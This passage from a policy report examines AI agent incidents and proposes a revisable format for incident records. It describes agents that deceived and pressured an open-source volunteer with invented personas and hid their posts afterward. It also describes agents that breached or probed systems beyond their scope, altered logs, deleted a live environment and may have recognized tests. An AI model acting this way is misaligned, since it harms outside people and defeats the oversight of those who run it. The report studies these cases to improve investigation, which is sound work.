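OpenAI's own evidence shows that the tendencies behind the incident had been growing for weeks. This makes it hard to fully accept the company's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, though the combination itself may have been rare. Agents had begun leaving each other notes during training in May. In one training run behind the main model, probing of off-limits infrastructure increased, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply.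 Some of this behavior had earned the model rewards. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the same kind of message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to explain an incident that it had partly caused. Its *Incident Report* covers a test in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with a large difference between models.

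| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. If the two were equally prone to misbehave and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs. This is evidence against the setup being the only cause. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Mythos 5's nine bad runs may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to misbehave.

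AISI's explanation acknowledges failures by its own staff. There was no real-time monitoring, and misconfigured prompts made the task look impossible within its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. That omission makes it harder to say exactly which rule the agents broke. But the model can't have needed a written rule to recognize that inventing several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code was unwelcome. The agent also concealed its behavior by editing its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged the code in public.

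In August, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. By October, it had better evidence from replaying the scenario. When the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. It should have fallen if the model had attacked because it thought the people were fictional. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside the institute's analysis, covers the nine Mythos 5 transcripts and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

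The developer and the evaluator therefore largely agree about July. They differ over what has happened since, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario and said more often that someone was testing them. The drop in attacks could be due to better training or to the models recognizing the test. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation because it sells the models, while the institute has some interest in the second because its work is testing models.

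Comparing only the runs in which a newer model never mentions a test would help a little, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Until someone finds a better way to separate the two, marking the problem as fixed would be premature.

This was perhaps the clearest public case of a model deceiving people, and it probably falls outside California's deception clause. The clause covers deception of the model's developer, but Mythos 5 tried to fool a volunteer who maintains open-source software, and the controls in place were the institute's, not Anthropic's. No investigation has found real-world harm, so the three harm-based triggers don't apply either. The public knows about the case because the institute chose to publish it.

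The institute also had something to gain from publishing. Its report calls the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and a body that has just exposed the public to AI agents has good reason to present the result as a discovery. But the report also lists the institute's own mistakes in detail, which makes the rest of it easier to believe.

### Amazon and the deleted environment

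In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and the service was down for 13 hours.

Amazon disputed this, saying that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. By default, Kiro asks for permission before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that the outage affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region. The newspaper also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon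 denied that any second event had affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same, but that doesn't explain why the agent did it. Most engineers asked to change a live system would not start by deleting it, and one who did would have to explain why.

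Amazon built the agent, deployed it, ran the service that failed and investigated the failure. In the other two disputes, different organizations filled these roles, so their accounts could be checked against each other. Nobody outside Amazon has seen the transcript, which would show whether the agent knew the system was live, whether it considered a smaller change and whether anyone approved the plan. Nothing published suggests deliberate misbehavior. Without the transcript, an outsider can record the operational fault that Amazon admits but should leave the agent's part undetermined.

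Amazon's fix is weak evidence of what the company thought about the cause. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would limit a careless engineer and a careless agent equally.

### What an outside investigator adds

Outsiders had very different levels of access in these cases and in METR's other recent work.

| Investigation | Material | Able to rerun the main model? | Who could limit publication |
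|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the intrusion | Its own records | No, after it locked the model away | OpenAI |
| Wijk and colleagues on the intrusion | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | No | OpenAI could redact |
| AISI on its own test | All 122 runs | Yes | AISI |
| Anthropic on AISI's test | Nine Mythos 5 transcripts | Yes | Anthropic |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report | The report only | No | Anthropic could veto |
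| Financial Times on Kiro | Interviews | No | The newspaper |

Access to transcripts is only useful if the set is reasonably complete. On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more broadly selected set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. They revised their report substantially as a result. To check the new set, they took 100 random messages from the message board, looked in the set for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A company investigating itself might easily not think to run such a check, which an outsider has every reason to do.

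Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For instance, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to check the summary, it suggested that the first may have made the conduct sound too alarming. Although the investigators were independent of OpenAI, they relied on its model, and this error favored the model.

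Outside investigators couldn't rerun the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible response to a model that had just broken into another company, but it also removed the most direct way to settle why the model did it. An investigator with access could have told fresh copies that the scorer checks only the answer and not the method. If they then stopped targeting Hugging Face, the scorer was the motive. If they kept going until they heard that no solutions were stored there, they had been after the answers. A developer could keep such a model contained and still allow these tests by holding it in a sealed environment. AISI's replays of Mythos 5 show how much difference such testing makes.

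Investigators may be only partly free to publish what they find. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it allowed at most thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which is why many of the quotations are paraphrases. The investigators could state where these limits had affected the report and whether that mattered to their conclusions.

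The agreed scope probably restricted them more than the redactions did. It consisted of seven questions, and OpenAI had added the last one, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehavior. That question is fair, but the likely answer is yes, which puts part of the blame on the test. The scope left out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover these root causes, and that METR says this could take weeks or months.

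METR does not appear to have published its review of Anthropic's own break-ins by early December 2026. Two other METR publications about Anthropic are easy to mistake for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

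The review of the break-ins has already improved the record, though. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed the fourth incident. Anthropic says its staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting files for METR. METR is also due to review the UK institute's incident, but in August the two were still working out the review's scope.

All of these reviews needed the consent of the organization under review. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The law therefore doesn't protect an employee who reports that a colleague has filed deception as a bug. The European Commission has more power, since the AI Act lets it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to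 evaluate the models. American air crash investigators have still more power, because they can examine the wreckage without the airline's consent.

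## A record format that keeps the cause open to revision

An investigator who gains access months after an incident can use only the evidence someone has kept, and the record needs a place for any new finding about the cause. A better format would hold several possible causes, list the evidence for each, and keep earlier findings visible after a revision. Much of this format can come from four published proposals.

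### What four proposals already provide

Sidhu and colleagues include a reporting template designed for incomplete knowledge. A reporter files an initial report, then follow-up and final reports under the same identifier, and marks dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter describes the system's behavior without causal explanations and lists suspected causes separately. But the checklist of causes has a single box for a "model issue", so a reporter would tick the same box for the drive wipe and the blocked deletion.

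Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed list. Their system factors include training data and scaffolding, their contextual factors include unclear tasks and faulty tools, and their cognitive errors cover failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They link each kind of factor to the information an investigator needs to check it. For example, an investigator can find a failed filter in the scaffolding logs or an ambiguous request in the user's prompt. The category of cognitive errors is very broad, though, since it includes both an agent that misreads a request and one that tries to manipulate a user into buying something.

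*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* adds an explicit null hypothesis, which investigators keep until the evidence counts against it. The hypothesis is "benign but harmful" behavior, in which a model working as built causes harm without any attack. This discourages investigators from assuming an adversary. But the alternatives are mainly attacks, such as poisoned training data or instructions hidden in a document, plus gradual drift in the model's behavior. If an agent deliberately got around a block without being attacked, its behavior would therefore count as "benign but harmful". An incident record has to separate ordinary error from deliberate misbehavior within that hypothesis.

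The Agent Incident Registry has the strictest rules on sources. Kumar and colleagues give each record an identifier that they never reassign, and they mark missing information as missing. They also mark records in which the agent's role is debatable. Readers need these marks to calculate how much the debatable records could change a result. Among the records in which the agent acted, 33 percent involved realized harm. Leaving out the debatable records gives 32 percent, and reassigning them all to move the figure as far as possible in either direction gives a low of 27 percent and a high of 42 percent.

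### The fields

The table combines these parts. The combination is new, as is everything marked "new", and nobody has tried it in a working archive.

| Field | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and dates | A permanent number; when the event began, ended and came to light, each known, estimated or unknown | Sidhu and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
| Observed conduct | What the system did, without motives, and a log line or quotation for each act | Sidhu and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
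| Actor attribution | Which system or person performed each act, how sure the classifier is, and whether anyone disputes it | Kumar and colleagues; Lemieux and Abouzeid for the separate confidence rating |
| Authorization | Whether anyone entitled to permit the act had done so | New as a separate field |
| Scope | Whether the target was part of the task, and who had set the limits | New as a separate field |
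| Concealment | What the system hid, if anything, and from whom | METR's catalog scores deception separately; "from whom" is new |
| Candidate causes | A probability range for each cause, with the evidence for and against it and the type of evidence | Factors from Ezell and colleagues; ranges and evidence types are new |
| Main category and boundary flag | One category for counting, plus any other cause that may well have contributed | Adapted from the rules for banks |
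| Classifier and access | Who decided, their ties to the developer, what they examined, and who could block publication | *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*; Jurkovic and colleagues |
| Preserved evidence | What exists, who holds it and until when | Ezell and colleagues |
| Revision history | Every earlier version, with the date, the change and the reason | Sidhu and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues; keeping every version is new |

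Authorization, scope and concealment need separate fields because an agent can fail on one but not the others. Mythos 5 had permission to attack a fictional company, but the systems it reached were real, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. Each field also needs a "never stated" option, since nobody had told Mythos 5 which systems were off limits. The concealment field has to name who was deceived because a legal duty can depend on it, as in California.

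The candidate causes are capability error, operational fault, human misuse (including outside attacks), deliberate misbehavior, and recklessness or biased reasoning. Recklessness and biased reasoning have their own category because they don't fit well under either error or deliberate misbehavior. For each cause, the classifier estimates the probability that it contributed materially to the event. The estimates don't have to add up to 100 percent, since it can be nearly certain that an open network path and a reckless model both contributed. If the estimates had to add up to 100 percent, every strong finding about the setup would look like evidence in the model's favor, which is roughly the mistake Anthropic made in July.

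A cause with an estimated probability below 20 percent counts as unlikely, one between 20 and 80 percent as open, and one above 80 percent as probable. "Undetermined" then applies to a single cause, and the rest of the record can still be definite. The cutoffs are arbitrary, but an archive has to choose some in advance. The classifier chooses the main category, and the boundary flag is set automatically for any other cause whose probability range reaches 20 percent. Shambaugh's 20 percent estimate that an operator ordered or approved the matplotlib post would just meet that threshold.

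How confidently a classifier can identify a cause depends on their access. *AI Forensics* imagines an AI adviser that steers a financial firm's clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's developer has the weights and training data (white-box access) and can trace the behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has only logs, prompts and tool records (grey-box access) and reaches medium confidence. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs (black-box access) reaches low confidence. The record should list the access a classifier had separately from the access they used, which may be narrower. In July, for example, Anthropic had white-box access but mostly read transcripts.

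Jurkovic and colleagues at METR open their review of Anthropic's risk report with two short statements that other reviewers could copy. One describes what they saw, and the other Anthropic's power over publication and the minor changes made after Anthropic commented.

### What to keep, and for how long

To test a possible cause later, an investigator needs the full transcript, the exact model version, all the prompts, every tool output and the permissions the agent had at the time. Ezell and colleagues add the sampling settings, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and a log of changes to the model and scaffolding.

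In long runs, the software periodically compresses older text so that the model has room to continue. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged possible harm for hundreds of actions, then did so in about 40 percent of answers right after a compression. An investigator therefore needs a transcript that includes both the complete history and the text the model had in front of it at each step. The text at each step disappears quickly unless someone logs it. *AI Forensics* ranks it as the most short-lived evidence after the contents of the chips' memory, followed by logs, with weights and training data lasting longest. Losing the activations in that memory matters less if the developer keeps the weights and the exact text, because it can then recompute them, at least approximately.

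The people who first notice a harm often can't get the evidence that best explains its cause. A provider may also update a model without telling customers, so an investigator may test a different system from the one involved in the incident. *AI Forensics* therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behavior and the model version and settings that produced it. There is not yet a standard method for establishing this link.

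In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Thirty days is probably too short. Banks take 299 days on average to discover internal fraud. If misconduct by agents surfaced equally slowly, with the same chance of discovery each day, then for a retention period T and an average delay τ,

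share discovered while the logs exist = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

This gives about 10 percent for 30 days, 45 percent for six months and 91 percent for two years. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident only in August, and could do so because it had kept its evaluation transcripts.

A reasonable rule would be to keep logs from ordinary agents for six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. For agents that can delete data, spend money, publish or reach other companies' systems, two years would be better. Once someone opens an incident record, the holder should keep the evidence unchanged until the review closes and for perhaps five years afterwards. These specific periods are this report's proposal, but Ezell and colleagues also recommend a default period that is longer in risky settings and that developers extend during investigations.

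Storing the logs is a smaller problem than protecting privacy. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes, though snapshots of files and tools need much more. But the logs may contain customers' medical questions or bank details. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymized data, and that collecting less data leaves investigators with less to trace. They treat this as a trade-off for each organization to settle.

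Stored evidence is also a security risk. A transcript of a successful attack may contain working methods and stolen credentials. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript in redacted form and, in July, withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. An archive should likewise keep a sealed full copy and publish a redacted one. Sidhu and colleagues recommend limited access and storage that makes tampering detectable. One way to detect tampering is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The agent must not be able to write to the log, since OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions. The developer also has to guard the weights of a model that it might otherwise have deleted.

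### When to reopen a finding

Any one of four conditions should start a second review. All four applied to the Mythos 5 package incident within about a month.

| Trigger | What sets it off | When it applied to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own account | A finding about cause has no support beyond the chain of thought or the model's answers | July 30 |
| Severity | Unauthorized access to an outsider's system, an irreversible loss, or an act that could easily have led to either | July 30 |
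| Repeated pattern | A second record describes similar conduct by the same model | August 4 |
| New evidence | A log, statement or test could move a cause across a cutoff | August, during Anthropic's experiments |

The second case, which repeated the pattern, came from the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own test. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a network path left open by mistake couldn't explain that case and became a weaker explanation for the first. A repeated pattern is most informative when the setups differ in this way.

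Someone other than the person who first classified the incident should do the review within a fixed period, such as 90 days. "No change" is an acceptable result if the reviewer gives reasons. The review doesn't always require reruns. For a small incident, the reviewer may only reread the log without the chain of thought.

The people harmed should be able to request a review, as should the user, deployer, developer, regulators, archive editors, outside researchers and employees of the companies involved. Requesters would have to name a trigger and cite evidence, so that an archive can quickly reject repeat requests. Whoever assigned the original label shouldn't decide whether to reopen it. This is a practical problem for the Agent Incident Registry, because Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products. They planned a correction process independent of their employer,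 but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026.

The archive can't force a developer to hand over a transcript on request, as the dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent illustrates. It can at least record the refusal, which gives readers a reason to distrust a confident label from that developer.

### The Mythos 5 package incident, recorded twice

The next table fills in the main fields from Anthropic's July 30 and September 9 publications. Anthropic gave no probabilities, so the ranges are illustrative readings of its evidence.

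| Field | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed conduct | Published a malicious package, online for roughly one hour; 15 real systems ran it; used one company's leaked credentials | Same, but online for about 90 minutes; all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors that test new packages |
| Actor attribution | Claude Mythos 5; near certain | Same |
| Authorization | To attack a fictional company | Same |
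| Scope | Never stated; real systems affected | Same |
| Concealment | Not addressed | No attempt to hide evidence |
| Operational fault | Over 95%: false prompt, open network path | Over 95%: same |
| Capability error | 50–80%: the model wrote that the internet was simulated | 20–50%: the false prompt may explain the first mistake, but copies of the model recognized most of the evidence as real |
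| Recklessness or biased reasoning | 20–50%: it wrote that a real attack would be "NOT okay", then went to great lengths | Over 90%: reruns, follow-up questions, comparison with other models |
| Deliberate misbehavior | Under 10%: no goal of its own | 10–40%: contradictory answers and weak signs of unspoken doubt, but no goal beyond the task |
| Human misuse | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Main category | Operational fault | Recklessness or biased reasoning |
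| Boundary flag | Capability error; recklessness or biased reasoning | Operational fault; capability error; deliberate misbehavior |
| Classifier and access | Anthropic, on its own model, after one week; mostly transcripts | Anthropic again; transcripts, questions, reruns and activations; METR's review still to come |

A reader of the July version would learn that Anthropic mainly blamed the setup, as the trade press reported. They would also see that the case for an honest mistake relied on the model's own words, that recklessness had not been ruled out, and that a second review was already due. These are good reasons not to cite the incident as a settled example of operational failure.

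The September version describes almost the same conduct as before but puts it under a different main category. The new category therefore came mostly from tests of the model, with little new information about what it had done. The operational fault is as well established as before, so the developer had two things to fix. Whether Mythos 5 misbehaved deliberately remains unresolved because the tests don't establish what it knew.

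The package's reported time online rose from roughly one hour in the July version to about 90 minutes in the September 9 version. On September 10 Anthropic corrected it to less than an hour, so the September 9 version was less accurate than July's on this detail. The revision history therefore has to cover every field. It would also include an entry for August 31, when Anthropic reported that an in-depth analysis was under way. Until then, a reader of the July post could easily have thought the matter closed.

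The July ranges were estimated with hindsight. A classifier working on July 30 might have put recklessness at 10 percent, which would have been too low to trigger the recklessness flag. The review would still have started, because the severity trigger and the trigger for a model's own account don't depend on that estimate.

### Objections

A shop owner whose agent has deleted a list of orders can't be expected to fill in eleven fields. The first report should therefore require only what happened and when, the product involved, the agent's permissions and a copy of the log, with "unknown" allowed in every field. The agent's software could attach most of this automatically, and the developer or archive would assess the causes. These reports are worth collecting because people can notice what automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which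 people reported 38 percent of incidents. But if the software kept no log, the cause will probably stay undetermined even with a shorter form.

Probability ranges can make guesses look like measurements, but a label such as "unintentional" involves the same guess and doesn't show how uncertain it is. An archive can also check its ranges by fully investigating a random sample of records. If 60 out of 100 incidents rated at 20–50 percent turn out to be deliberate, its classifiers are setting their ranges too low. Where reviewers disagree, the record should keep both ranges. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and what the evidence showed. If no investigation can settle what a model "knew", an archive can't check its estimates of that, and their precision may well be false.

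A developer could avoid raising the boundary flag by entering 15 percent instead of 20, and its lawyers might well prefer the lower number. A nervous reviewer could flag everything. Archives can publish how often each classifier raises the flag and how many of its estimates fall just below the cutoff, which would expose crude manipulation. Random audits by outsiders with full access would work much better, and without them no format can stop a developer that controls all the evidence from choosing its numbers.

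Open cases may pile up until nobody reads them. Each should have a review date, and the archive should publish the number of open cases and their age. It can also estimate how many are deliberate by investigating a random sample. If reviewers investigate 40 of 206 open records and find 5 deliberate cases, the best estimate for all 206 is about 26, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 54. Some records will never be resolved because the logs are gone. The archive can close these as "evidence exhausted" and leave the ranges in place, but it shouldn't reclassify the records as capability error just to tidy the figures.

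Revisions also change past counts, which makes trends hard to read. Suppose reviewers at first rate 10 of January's incidents as probably deliberate and raise that to 16 by July, while June's incidents start at 12. Comparing January's revised 16 with June's 12 suggests a fall, but comparing the first ratings, 10 and 12, suggests a rise. Since the format keeps every version, readers can compare counts made equally long after each month. New categories are harder to handle. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". An archive that adds a category can estimate the effect by classifying a sample of old records under both schemes. That works only if the old records contain the necessary evidence, and most existing ones don't, so counts in the new format can't be combined with today's figures into one trend.
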